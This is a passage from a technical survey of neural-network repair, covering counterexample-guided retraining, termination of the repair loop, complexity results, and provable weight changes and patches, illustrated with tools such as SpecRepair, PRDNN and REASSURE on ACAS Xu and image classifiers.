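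On the test counterexamples, retraining raised average precision by 14 to 16 percentage points and recall by 6 to 15, depending on the sampling method. Cropping, flipping and blurring the original pictures raised each measure by less than 5 points. The experiment had no control like Pulina and Tacchella's random points, which here would be 750 new pictures chosen regardless of whether the network fails on them, so some of the improvement may come from having more new pictures.

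The program also records the features of each counterexample in an "error table". In one set of 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a white car from behind on a forest road, with the other cars facing the camera. Sampling guided by patterns like this found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling. Training on 250 images found this way worked about as well as training on 750 others.

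Dreossi and colleagues then repeated the loop. The first round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. Accuracy on the original test set rose slightly. They treat the growing search time as an informal measure of assurance. It suggests that failures became rarer among the pictures this generator can produce, but the loop has no verifier to prove that none remain.

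A similar loop improved a prototype network for taxiing aircraft. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), one round of finding failures in a flight simulator, diagnosing them and retraining raised the rate at which the system met its specification from 55% to 86%. A 14% failure rate would still be far too high for a safety-critical system.

### Penalising violations

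SpecRepair, the tool of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, needs no labels for its counterexamples. It continues training from the existing weights with the loss

$$\lambda(\theta) + \sum_i \mu_i \max\bigl(0,\, -f(\mathrm{net}_\theta(x_i))\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ is the original loss on the original data, $x_i$ is a counterexample, and $f$ is the satisfaction function, which is negative when the output is forbidden. A counterexample adds to the loss only while the network still violates the specification on it. Each weight $\mu_i$ starts at 1, and the tool doubles it if the violation survives a round of training. The balance between old data and new corrections therefore adjusts itself, and a stubborn counterexample eventually dominates the loss.

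SpecRepair searches for counterexamples with a general-purpose optimiser because it is faster than a verifier. It calls the verifier ERAN only when the optimiser finds none. If ERAN does not complete the proof, SpecRepair returns to training. In most cases, one call to ERAN is enough.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with three other tools on 36 repair problems for the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of three hours each. nRepair passes violating inputs to a modified copy of the network. DL2 adds logical rules to the training loss but does not verify the result. The third tool uses a solver to look for the smallest change to the weights that would repair the network.

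| Tool | Networks repaired | Median accuracy | Median change in scores | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 1,996 | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 6.0 | 10,841 s |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – | – | timed out |

nRepair was much faster and repaired one more network, but it changed the scores enormously, because it tries to preserve only the chosen advisory. SpecRepair failed to finish six problems in time, and ERAN could not decide two more. Its high median also hides one repaired network with an accuracy of only 14.5%, although its scores had changed by just 0.15 on average. When two advisories have nearly equal scores, a very small change can reverse their order.

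"Accuracy" here means agreement with the original network. The ACAS Xu training data are not public, so the researchers sampled random inputs and used the original network's outputs both to retrain and to test. This measures how much the repair changed the network, but the original network was faulty, so correcting its errors could lower the measured accuracy. In their later experiments, Boetius and colleagues removed counterexamples from the comparison to avoid this.

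Each of 100 repair problems required a network that reads handwritten digits to be locally robust around one image. SpecRepair solved all 100, nRepair 84 and DL2 10. The networks repaired by SpecRepair had a median accuracy of 96.0%, down from 97.8% for the original network. SpecRepair also succeeded on all ten problems that required robustness around ten images at once, but accuracy fell to 93.1%. That is a substantial loss for guarantees around ten images, and it suggests that repairing a network around thousands of images this way would be impractical.

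Results on a CIFAR-10 classifier are harder to interpret. SpecRepair solved 88 of 100 problems in a median of 71 minutes, with an accuracy of 69.6%. DL2 solved all 100 but took over seven hours, with an accuracy of 61.8%. The original network was only 58.6% accurate, so the additional training probably improved a network that had not been fully trained, which would hide any accuracy lost to the repair itself.

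### Training on the corners of every unsafe region

In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) compute all of a network's counterexamples. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and is linear on each one. If the set of forbidden outputs has flat boundaries, the inputs in a piece that produce a forbidden output therefore form a flat-sided region. Their tool finds every such region and adds its corners to the original training data, labelling each with the closest allowed output. It then retrains the network and computes the regions again, repeating until none are left and accuracy is above a chosen threshold.

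They argue that the corners represent the whole region and include its worst violation. This is true when the forbidden outputs have a single boundary. With several boundaries, the worst violation can lie in the middle, for example when a different advisory comes close to replacing the forbidden one at each corner. The final check covers the entire region, so poorly chosen training points can require extra rounds but cannot lead to a false guarantee.

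The researchers tested the tool on 45 networks for HorizontalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu with public training data. Eleven violated at least one of three safety rules, and the tool repaired all of them. Repair changed accuracy by −0.31 to +2.25 percentage points. Because the researchers measured accuracy on real data, this is better evidence that repair preserves accuracy than agreement with a faulty network would be. Nine repairs took at most three rounds and less than a minute, while the slowest took 14 rounds and 18 minutes.

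They also repaired three networks that land a simulated rocket, five times each. The tool used reinforcement learning without labels, starting landings from the unsafe states and penalising unsafe actions. All 15 repairs succeeded, taking between 5 and 44 minutes each, and average reward changed by between −16.5% and +8.8%.

In the rocket controller, removing violations of one rule sometimes created violations of the other. One rule requires the controller to stop the rocket tilting further left, and the other further right. Yang and colleagues attribute the new violations to the two rules covering input regions that are close together but require different actions. No such violations appeared in the aircraft networks, where the rules cover regions far apart. These results fit Huang and colleagues' concern that training on counterexamples could distort a network's behaviour near them. The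 tool can correct such side effects because it checks both rules in every round, but it would miss any damage to behaviour that no rule describes.

Computing every region is slow because a network can have exponentially many pieces. The tool quickly discards many safe pieces, but these experiments still used networks with at most 300 ReLUs and nine inputs.

### Generating data around each counterexample

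Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, collect up to 50 counterexamples per round. They label each with the closest allowed output, add random noise to make 20 more points around it, and keep the new points that satisfy the rule being verified. They retrain the network from random weights in each round.

Their networks score how appropriate eight household tasks are for a robot in a given situation, and are trained on 11,050 examples rated by people. Under the first rule, mopping must be the least appropriate task when a child is within 0.6 metres. Only about 2% of the examples involve a child that close, and roughly three quarters of those break the rule. The loop therefore has to override some of the human ratings as well as correct the network's mistakes.

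The networks satisfied this rule for all 15 combinations of size and learning rate, after 16 to 65 rounds that took between 14 minutes and two and a half hours in total. Prediction error on test data changed little, from 0.059–0.066 before retraining to 0.061–0.067 after. But in 12 of the 15 cases the error ended at 0.066 or 0.067, whatever the size of the network. That might happen if the networks had learned to give nearly the same answer in every situation. The error of a constant answer would show whether they had, but Zavatteri and colleagues do not report it.

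The second rule requires that mopping near a person never be rated more appropriate than mopping near an animal. Most networks satisfied it within 11 rounds, but one needed 136 rounds and more than 14 hours before it was proven to comply. By then the loop had added 118,480 examples, about 13 times the size of the original training set. These had largely displaced the task the network was meant to learn, and its error had risen from 0.06 to 0.161.

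### Adding data or changing the loss

| Work | What it adds | Source of the correct output | Proof at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulina and Tacchella | One point per round | Simulator or the network itself | Yes |
| Dreossi and colleagues | Hundreds of failing images | Image generator | No |
| Bauer-Marquart and colleagues | A penalty for each counterexample | None needed | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Corners of all unsafe regions | Closest allowed output, or rewards | Yes |
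| Zavatteri and colleagues | Counterexamples and points around them | Closest allowed output | Yes |

These results are not a fair basis for ranking the methods, because the networks, rules and measures of accuracy all differ. Wei and colleagues directly compared two approaches on a database index. Adding labelled counterexamples produced a verified network in 4 hours, while adding a loss term had not succeeded after 24 hours. But their loss term penalised bounds computed over whole regions, so the result is only weak evidence about SpecRepair's penalty on individual points.

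They also compared Ouroboros with a plain loop in the style of NeVer on five tasks from databases and operating systems. Ouroboros was 2.8 times as fast on average. On one task it took 25 seconds instead of 175, and on another it finished in about 8 minutes while the plain loop reached the 10-minute limit. On the four tasks where they measured it, test accuracy stayed within two percentage points of ordinary training. These networks have at most 13 inputs, which Wei and colleagues give as one reason why adding data works well for them. With so few inputs, samples around the counterexamples can cover much of the limited space where counterexamples occur. That is much less likely for an image classifier with thousands of inputs.

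## Whether the loop of finding and removing counterexamples ends

A synthesis tool that works with four-bit words must eventually stop, because there are only sixteen inputs and each can be a counterexample only once. A neural network takes real numbers as inputs, and there are infinitely many of those even between 0 and 1, so its retraining loop may never run out of counterexamples. After a hundred rounds, an engineer cannot tell whether the loop needs one more round or will never finish.

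Zavatteri and colleagues acknowledge that their loop might continue forever even if some network satisfies the rule. Their slowest run took 136 rounds. They argue that the loop ends with high probability, because learning theory shows that a finite number of training examples is enough. But under that theory, the trained network can still be wrong on a small share of random inputs, while the loop stops only when there are no counterexamples. They leave a proof to future work.

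### Repair as an optimisation problem

Boetius and colleagues write repair as the problem

$$\min_\theta \; J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\mathrm{net}_\theta(x)) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } x \in X.$$

Here $f$ is the satisfaction function, which is negative when an output is forbidden, and $J$ measures what the repair should preserve. For example, $J$ can be the loss on the original training data or the distance from the original weights. This is a robust optimisation problem, meaning the solution must satisfy a constraint for every value in a set, which here is infinite.

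The loop replaces the infinite set with the counterexamples found so far. After $N$ of them it solves

$$\min_\theta \; J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\mathrm{net}_\theta(x_i)) \ge 0 \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, N.$$

The verifier then searches $X$ for the input with the lowest value of $f$ under the new weights. If that value is negative, the input becomes $x_{N+1}$. Otherwise the loop stops.

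If the loop stops and training has found the lowest $J$ for the finite problem, the weights are optimal as well as safe. The finite problem has fewer constraints, so it allows all the weights that the full problem allows, and usually others too. If the weights with the lowest $J$ in this larger set also satisfy the full problem's constraints, no weights in the smaller set can do better. The same argument works for a local minimum, where no nearby allowed weights have a lower $J$. Training often fails to reach even a local minimum. The weights may then not be optimal, but the network is still safe because the verifier has checked it.

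Whether the loop stops depends on the model, the input set and the choice of counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues proved results for four of the five cases below and left the other open. The first two results also require a linear specification.

| Model | Input set | Counterexamples | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded, with flat sides | Most-violating | Yes |
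| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Box | Most-violating | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Most-violating | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Most-violating | No |
| Even a linear model | Bounded | Arbitrary | No |

### When the worst inputs are corners

For a linear model, $f$ changes at a constant rate in any direction, so it reaches its lowest value at a corner of the input set. After each repair, the model satisfies the specification at every corner found so far, so the verifier cannot return any of them again. A box with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ corners, so the loop ends after at most $2^n$ counterexamples, or 32 for five inputs.

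A single neuron is not linear, but its output is monotonic in each input when the others are fixed. From any worst input, one can therefore move along each axis in turn, in the direction that does not raise $f$, and reach a corner that is just as bad. The proof assumes that the verifier returns a corner when several inputs tie for the worst.

For linear models, an engineer can skip the loop and impose the constraint at every corner. Boetius and colleagues did this for models in a database index, which have one input and therefore two corners per property. A standard solver finds the best weights that satisfy the constraints or proves that none exist. When predictions had to be within 100 positions of the right one, 72% of the models met the specification with this method, compared with 58% with SpecRepair and 30% with a reimplementation of Ouroboros. The method is exact apart from a small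 numerical margin, so no linear model could have met the specification in the remaining cases.

The corner argument fails even for a network with two neurons, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which computes the absolute value of $x$. If the output must be at least 0.1 for every $x$ between −1 and 1, the worst input is 0, the middle of the interval. In a larger network, the worst input can be anywhere and can move each time the weights change, so the loop has no finite list of candidates to exhaust.

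### Two loops that never end

The example for unbounded inputs has one adjustable number, $\theta$. The network outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\theta)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta - x)$, which must add up to at least 1 for every real number $x$. The cost function $J$ is the first output, so it is zero for every $\theta \ge 0$.

Suppose the loop starts at $\theta = 0$. Both outputs are then zero for every $x \ge 0$, and the verifier may return $x = 0$. Setting $\theta = 1$ removes this counterexample at zero cost, but $x = 1$ now fails. Setting $\theta = 2$ removes that one, but $x = 2$ then fails, and so on. The solution is $\theta = -1$, which makes the first output 1 for every input but has a cost of 1. The loop never reaches it because a larger $\theta$ always removes the known counterexamples at zero cost. If the inputs had to lie between −10 and 10, the same loop would stop at $\theta = 11$.

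This has little direct bearing on practice, since specifications usually have bounded input sets. Property 2 of ACAS Xu sets no upper limit on the distance to the other aircraft, but the network's input range does. Gradient-based training would also fail on this example, but for a different reason. Small changes in $\theta$ don't change the size of the violation, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for removing even the first counterexample.

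The second example shows why the choice of counterexample matters. Take the linear model

$$\mathrm{net}_\theta(x) = \theta - x, \qquad 0 \le x \le 1,$$

require its output never to be negative, and let $J(\theta) = |\theta|$. Without any constraints, the best choice is $\theta = 0$. The most-violating counterexample is $x = 1$, where the output is −1. The smallest $\theta$ that corrects it is 1, which also makes the output non-negative everywhere else, so the loop ends after one repair.

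Now suppose the verifier may return any counterexample, and that it returns

$$\frac16, \; \frac14, \; \frac{3}{10}, \; \frac13, \; \dots, \; \frac12 - \frac{1}{N+2}, \; \dots$$

Each repair raises $\theta$ just far enough to correct the latest input, so $\theta$ takes the same values as the inputs. The next input is always slightly larger, so it is always a genuine counterexample. The loop continues forever with $\theta$ below 1/2. It never comes close to a full repair, since every input from 1/2 to 1 still fails after any number of rounds.

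### Requiring a margin

A small change makes this example end. Suppose each repair must make the output at least $m$ at every known counterexample, while the verifier still looks only for negative outputs. After the counterexample $x_N$ the loop sets $\theta = x_N + m$, and an input can fail only if it is larger than $\theta$. Therefore

$$x_{N+1} > x_N + m.$$

All the counterexamples lie between 0 and 1, so there can be at most about $1/m$ of them. With $m = 0.1$, the first counterexample, 1/6, raises $\theta$ to about 0.27, which also corrects 1/4. The next, 3/10, raises it to 0.4. The next member of the sequence that still fails is 9/22, about 0.41, and correcting it raises $\theta$ to 0.51. The whole sequence is now safe, so the verifier has to return a larger counterexample. The loop ends after at most ten counterexamples, and the final $\theta$ is at most 1.1 instead of the optimal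 1.

A similar argument works for many other problems. Mutapcic and Boyd (2008), in *Cutting-Set Methods for Robust Convex Optimization with Pessimizing Oracles*, study a loop that stops once the largest violation is at most some tolerance $V$. They assume that the solutions lie in a ball of radius $R$, and that moving a solution by one unit changes any constraint by at most $G$. A rejected solution violates a constraint by more than $V$, while every later solution satisfies it, so the two must be more than $V/G$ apart. Only a limited number of points so far apart fit into the ball. With $n$ variables there can be at most

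$$\left(\frac{2RG}{V} + 1\right)^n$$

of them. (The printed formula omits the 2, although the argument requires it.) The title mentions convex problems, but the proof uses convexity nowhere. Convexity only makes each round's optimisation tractable.

For network repair, a margin $m$ can replace the tolerance. The old weights give a negative $f$ at the counterexample and all later weights give at least $m$, so each later set of weights is more than $m/G$ from the old set. This holds for any counterexample, not only the worst. Therefore, if the inputs and weights have fixed limits and $f$ changes at a limited rate, a loop with a margin must end, either with a safe network or in a round where it finds no permitted weights that achieve the margin at every known counterexample.

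The bound is too large to be a useful time limit. Its exponent is the number of weights, about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network, so it exceeds $2^{13000}$ whenever $2RG/m$ is at least 1. Mutapcic and Boyd note that the actual number of rounds is typically far smaller. Their loop took 20 rounds to design an array of 40 antennas, allowing for errors in the antennas' positions, but that problem was convex, unlike network repair.

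### The open case

Boetius and colleagues could not determine whether the loop always ends for an ordinary network when the input set is bounded, each counterexample is the most-violating one, and there is no margin and no limit on the weights. The corner argument does not apply because the worst input can be anywhere in the set, and the runaway example does not apply because the inputs cannot grow forever.

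*Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) restates an older theorem by Blankenship and Falk that partly answers whether the loop ends. The theorem applies if the set of solutions allowed at the start is closed and bounded and the loop solves each round's problem exactly. The loop then either stops at an optimal solution or continues forever, and if it continues forever, any point that its solutions keep returning arbitrarily close to is optimal. An endless repair loop that meets these conditions would come arbitrarily close to a safe network, unlike the loop stuck below 1/2, but it might never produce a network that passes verification.

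The loop can also converge slowly. *Bounding-Focused Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (2023) describes a problem where adding the worst violation each time takes 27 points to converge, although one well-chosen point would be enough. The worst violation is therefore not always the most useful counterexample to add.

Later work does not appear to have settled the question. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) still describes the loop as having no general guarantee of ending. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (November 2026), Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, citing Boetius and colleagues, write that repair by fine-tuning gives up any guarantee of termination. Their method always ends, under some assumptions about its solver. It works on controllers that divide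 the possible states into finitely many cells and choose one action for each cell from a finite list, so there are only finitely many repairs to consider. It may still return "unknown".

A computer can also represent only finitely many inputs. A network with five 32-bit inputs can receive at most $2^{160}$ different combinations of values, so the loop must end if it checks the network exactly as the computer runs it and keeps every old counterexample corrected. This bound is too large to be useful in practice, and the argument does not apply to most verifiers because they treat inputs as real numbers.

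### First counterexample or worst counterexample

The negative result for arbitrary counterexamples applies to any verifier that stops at the first one it finds. To test whether this result matters in practice, Boetius and colleagues modified the verifier ERAN so that it could stop at the first counterexample or continue until it found the worst. They repaired the same networks with both versions, using one counterexample per round and allowing three hours per problem. Each ACAS Xu problem concerned one network that violated property 2, and each digit problem required robustness around 25 images.

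| | ACAS Xu, 34 problems | Handwritten digits, 50 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired using the worst counterexample | 28 | 48 |
| Repaired using the first counterexample | 34 | 50 |
| Worst counterexample took less time | 0% | 6% |
| First counterexample took less time | 97% | 86% |
| Worst counterexample took fewer rounds | 79% | 56% |
| First counterexample took fewer rounds | 18% | 20% |

The percentages come from Boetius and colleagues' conference talk, and the remaining cases were ties. The worst counterexample seems more informative. The 18% in the last row corresponds to six ACAS Xu networks, which must be the six that the slower version failed to repair in time. On the 28 networks that both versions repaired, using the worst counterexample therefore took fewer rounds in 27 cases and the same number in the other. But finding it took so long that the loop was nearly always slower overall.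 Both versions produced about equally accurate networks.

The experiments showed no sign of an endless loop. Some repairs failed because time ran out or because training could not remove the known counterexamples, but none failed after an unusually large number of rounds. Training was the main obstacle on a small collision-detection network, where both versions repaired only 90 of 100 problems.

Boetius and colleagues leave open why the loop ends in practice even with arbitrary counterexamples. Part of the reason may be that the endless sequence for $\theta - x$ requires a very particular input every time, and nothing in particular would lead a real verifier to return those inputs. Their experiments also required $f$ to be at least 0.0001 at each counterexample, a small margin of the kind described above. In the $\theta - x$ example, though, a margin that small would still allow up to 10,000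 rounds, so it probably doesn't explain why the loops ended quickly.

Starting each repair with a falsifier, as SpecRepair does, can save more time. On the digit problems, a gradient attack found counterexamples about ten times as fast as the verifier did when it stopped at the first one, and some of them were worse violations. Starting with this attack gave the fastest repair in 70% of cases, and using the verifier alone was fastest in 26%. On the ACAS Xu networks, the same attack generally found no counterexamples. Another falsifier was about ten times as fast as the verifier there, but it shortened the whole repair less than one might expect. It sometimes led to extra rounds or to networks that took longer to verify at the end.

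### How hard repair is in the worst case

Even if the loop always ends, repair may be harder than verification. Verification means deciding whether all inputs are safe for given weights, which is co-NP-complete, while repair means deciding whether there are weights for which all inputs are safe. Wurm studies a version of repair in which at most $k$ weights may change. With $k = 0$ this is verification, so this version is at least as hard.

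The upper bound on the complexity of repair depends on which values the weights can take. Wurm proves that repair is in the class $\Sigma_2^P$ if each changed weight must come from a finite grid, as it does when a chip stores weights in a few bits. This means that repair can be solved by guessing the new weights and then checking them with a single co-NP question, which is verification.

If the weights can be any real numbers, Wurm's bound is the class $\exists\forall\mathbb{R}$, which covers questions of the form "are there real numbers such that, for all other real numbers, these polynomial conditions hold?" The polynomials arise because a network multiplies each weight by the output of an earlier neuron, which may also depend on changed weights. In verification the weights are known, so fixing the state of every ReLU leaves only linear conditions.

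A related result by Wurm shows how much these products matter. Without activation functions, a network with fixed weights is easy to verify, because the problem is a linear program. If each weight may instead vary within an interval, and several connections can share a weight, as in a convolutional layer, the problem is to decide whether some choice of weights and input leads to a forbidden output. This is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even if the intervals are very narrow. Wurm leaves open whether this also holds when every connection has a separate weight.

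Wurm conjectures that repair is complete for its class in both cases, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class, but lists this as an open problem. Only the upper bounds have been proved. They imply that, for the piecewise linear networks and linear specifications Wurm considers, an algorithm can always decide whether a repair exists, although it may be too slow to be practical. The open termination question therefore concerns the loop of finding and removing counterexamples, not whether repair is decidable.

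Wurm notes that repair tools search over continuous weights and then round them, which changes the problem being solved. Rounding can make an output violate the limit again, so a proof for the unrounded weights may not hold for the deployed network.

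## Computing weight changes and patches that provably remove a fault

Several repair methods use a solver rather than training, as CEGIS does. They express the repair as constraints on the weights, so any solution is correct by construction on the chosen inputs. SpecRepair instead trains the network first and guarantees the result only if its verifier then completes a proof.

Repair is hard in general because changed weights from different layers are multiplied together. These products disappear if only one layer may change. Any ReLUs after that layer still complicate the repair, but changing only the last layer avoids this problem too, because no ReLUs follow it.

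### Solving for the last layer

For a fixed input, the values of the last hidden layer do not depend on the last layer's weights, so a tool can compute them by running the network and treat them as constants. Each output is then a linear function of the unknown weights, and requiring one class to score at least as high as another gives a linear inequality. Each counterexample contributes one or more of these inequalities. A linear programming solver finds the smallest weight change that satisfies them all, or proves that no change to this layer will work.

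Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \quad y_1 = h_1 - h_2, \quad y_2 = h_2 - h_1.$$

On the input (3, 4) the hidden values are 0 and 2, so the outputs are −2 and 2, and the network chooses class 2. Suppose the right answer is class 1. Since $h_1$ is zero, only the two weights on $h_2$ matter. If the repair adds $a$ to one and $b$ to the other, the outputs become

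$$y_1 = 2(-1 + a), \qquad y_2 = 2(1 + b),$$

and $y_1 \ge y_2$ holds exactly when $a - b \ge 2$. The solution whose largest single change is smallest is $a = 1$, $b = -1$. Both outputs are then 0, a tie that a small margin would break in favour of class 1.

As a side effect of this repair, class 2 can never win, because both weights on $h_2$ are now zero and the outputs are $h_1$ and $-h_1$. On (3, 1), for example, the original network chose class 2 by 4 to −4, while the repaired one chooses class 1 by 1 to −1. A repair that changes the weights as little as possible can therefore still change the network's behaviour greatly.

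Goldberger and colleagues also show how to change an inner layer. They hold the counterexample constant and build a new network whose inputs are the unknown weight changes, so finding a repair becomes an ordinary verification problem. But verification is NP-hard, and each additional counterexample adds another copy of the network to the problem, so their experiments change only the last layer.

One experiment used a network that reads handwritten digits, with 150 hidden neurons and 1,500 weights in its last layer. Its developers had trained it to give unexpected labels to 100 secret images, called watermarks, which let an owner recognise a stolen copy. For each watermark, the task was to find the smallest weight change that gave it any other label. The new label was always the one that had previously scored second highest. Correcting an output to the closest allowed one likewise promotes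 the second-highest-scoring option.

When the solver minimised the largest single weight change, removing one watermark lowered accuracy on normal digits from 97% to 87% on average. Removing five lowered it to 59%, and removing all 100 lowered it to 5%, worse than guessing. This objective does not penalise the solver for changing nearly all the weights a little. When the solver minimised the total change instead, accuracy after one removal averaged 94%, but was only 56% in the worst case.

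Goldberger and colleagues also ran the full repair loop, using the solver instead of training, on an ACAS Xu network that violates property 8. They stopped it after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third repair. The counterexamples lay far apart, so correcting one did little to correct the others.

### Repairing an inner layer

A weight in an inner layer has two effects. It changes the value that a neuron passes on, and it can also change whether the neuron is active at all. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, identify this as the obstacle to linear repair. In one of their examples, the output for inputs between 0 and 2 is

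$$y = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(wx - 1), \qquad w = 1.$$

At $x = 0.8$, raising $w$ does not change the output until $w$ reaches 1.25. The second neuron then becomes active and the output starts to rise, so the output is not a linear function of $w$.

Their solution is a decoupled network, which runs two copies of the original. One copy keeps the old weights and only determines which neurons are active. The other computes values with the new weights, but replaces a neuron's value with zero if that neuron is inactive in the first copy. Before any repair, the two copies are identical, so the decoupled network gives the same output as the original.

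Changing one layer in the copy that computes the values can no longer switch any neuron on or off. The repaired output on an input $x$ is therefore exactly

$$N'(x) = N(x) + J_x \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ lists the weight changes in that layer and $J_x$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to those weights. In an ordinary network this formula is only an approximation for small changes. For smooth activation functions, the second copy uses the tangent line at the point where the first copy evaluates the function, so the method can correct listed points in almost any feed-forward network.

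In the example, suppose the output must lie between −1 and −0.8 at $x = 0.5$, and between −0.2 and 0 at $x = 1.5$. The original outputs are −0.5 and −1. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the changes to the weights on $x$ in the two neurons, and $\Delta_3$ the change to the second neuron's bias. The constraints are

$$-1 \le -0.5 - 0.5\Delta_1 \le -0.8, \qquad -0.2 \le -1 - 1.5\Delta_1 + 1.5\Delta_2 + \Delta_3 \le 0.$$

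The solution with the smallest total change is $\Delta_1 = 0.6$, $\Delta_2 \approx 1.13$ and $\Delta_3 = 0$, which gives outputs of exactly −0.8 and −0.2.

However, the repaired function can have jumps. The second neuron still becomes active at $x = 1$, but its value there is now about 1.13 instead of 0, so the output jumps from −1.6 just below that point to about −0.47 just above it. The repaired system also has to store and run both copies.

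Sotoudeh and Thakur tested their tool, PRDNN, on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters that they restricted to nine classes. The network correctly labelled only 18.6% of 752 photographs from Natural Adversarial Examples, a collection of images that such classifiers commonly get wrong. PRDNN tried to repair the network by changing each of ten layers separately. For seven layers, it found a change that made the network label all 752 photographs correctly. It proved that no such change existed for two others and ran out of time on the last.

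The best of these repairs took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on normal photographs by 5.3 percentage points. An engineer would not know beforehand which layer is best, though, and trying them all in turn took over four hours. Fine-tuning the network until it labelled every photograph correctly took 82 to 153 minutes and lowered that accuracy by 13 to 15 points.

### From listed points to whole regions

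A repair that corrects one point depends heavily on which point the verifier returned. Suppose the output in the example must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5. At $x = 0.9$ the output is −0.9, and the smallest repair for this point is $\Delta_1 \approx -0.11$. After this repair, the output at $x = 1$ is about −0.89, still below −0.8, so the loop must continue.

Region repair corrects the entire interval at once. Repairing a decoupled network doesn't move the boundaries between its linear pieces, so the tool can compute the pieces in advance. The output is linear in $x$ on each piece, so it stays within the limits if it does so at the piece's corners. Here the pieces run from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 1.5, so the tool checks 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and it checks 1 from both sides because the function may jump there. The smallest solution is $\Delta_1 = -0.2$, which gives outputs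 of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7 at these points. The tool finds it without a counterexample, so the repair no longer depends on which one the verifier returns.

This reduces infinitely many inputs to a finite list, but the list can be enormous. For a network with $m$ neurons and an $n$-dimensional set of inputs, the number of pieces in theory grows roughly like $m^n$. With the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network, $m^n$ is 90,000 for a plane but more than two trillion for the full five-dimensional input space. The algorithm that Sotoudeh and Thakur use to compute the pieces handles only lines and planes.

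Lines can still express useful specifications. One experiment on a digit classifier used lines from clean images to the same images covered in fog, and required the correct label at every point in between. One hundred lines produced 16,024 corners. Repairing the last layer took 18 seconds, raised accuracy on other foggy digits from 19.5% to 65.5%, and lowered accuracy on clean ones by 5.9 points. With a well-chosen learning rate, fine-tuning on points sampled from the lines did better on both measures, reaching 79.5% on foggy digits and losing 3.2 points on clean ones. With another learning rate, it lost 31.4 points on clean digits. Fine-tuning also didn't guarantee the correct label at points between the samples.

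Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an ACAS Xu network on ten two-dimensional slices through the input region where it violates property 8. That property allows either of two advisories, a choice that a linear program cannot express, so at each corner they required whichever of the two the original network scored higher. The repair succeeded only when applied to the last layer, where it took 21 seconds. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples outside the ten slices and introduced no errors on 5,466 inputs that the network had already handled correctly.

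The remaining 290 counterexamples show that the network still violates property 8. Sotoudeh and Thakur contrast their result with that of Goldberger and colleagues, who had corrected the same network at only three points after several days. But those days included attempts to verify the property for all five inputs, which Sotoudeh and Thakur did not try when they repaired ten planes.

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, a tool that also uses linear programming but, as the title indicates, keeps the network's original architecture. *ADVREPAIR* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested APRNN on lists of adversarial examples. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, APRNN corrected every example in lists of up to 1,000, whereas PRDNN produced no result for lists of 500 or more. On one of these classifiers, however, correcting 1,000 examples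 with perturbations of up to 8/255 lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points, to little better than guessing. On a small digit classifier, APRNN corrected no examples in lists of 200 or more.

### Adding a patch to one linear piece

A repair tool can leave the weights unchanged and add a small network that corrects the output in one region of the input space and is zero elsewhere. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) presents REASSURE, which does this for ReLU networks. Given a counterexample, REASSURE uses the states of the ReLUs to compute the region around it where the network is linear, then solves for a linear correction that makes the output allowed throughout that region.

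Their example has inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and the output

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2),$$

which must stay between 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. Both ReLUs are active there, so on this piece $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which ranges from 0 at the corner (0.2, 0.4) to 3 at (1, 1). Adding the correction $p(x) = -\tfrac13(3x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ shrinks this range to between 0 and 2. No correction can be smaller at its largest point, because the output at (1, 1) must fall by at least 1. (The paper prints the correction $-\tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$, but this makes the output −0.3 at (0.2, 0.4), below the lower limit.)

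Every counterexample in this piece leads to the same correction. It makes no difference whether the verifier returned (0.9, 0.9) or (1, 0.8).

To confine the correction to the piece, REASSURE builds a support function $g$ out of ReLUs. The function is 1 on the piece and falls to 0 just outside it, over a strip whose width shrinks as a parameter $\gamma$ grows. The patch is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p + Kg - K) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-p + Kg - K),$$

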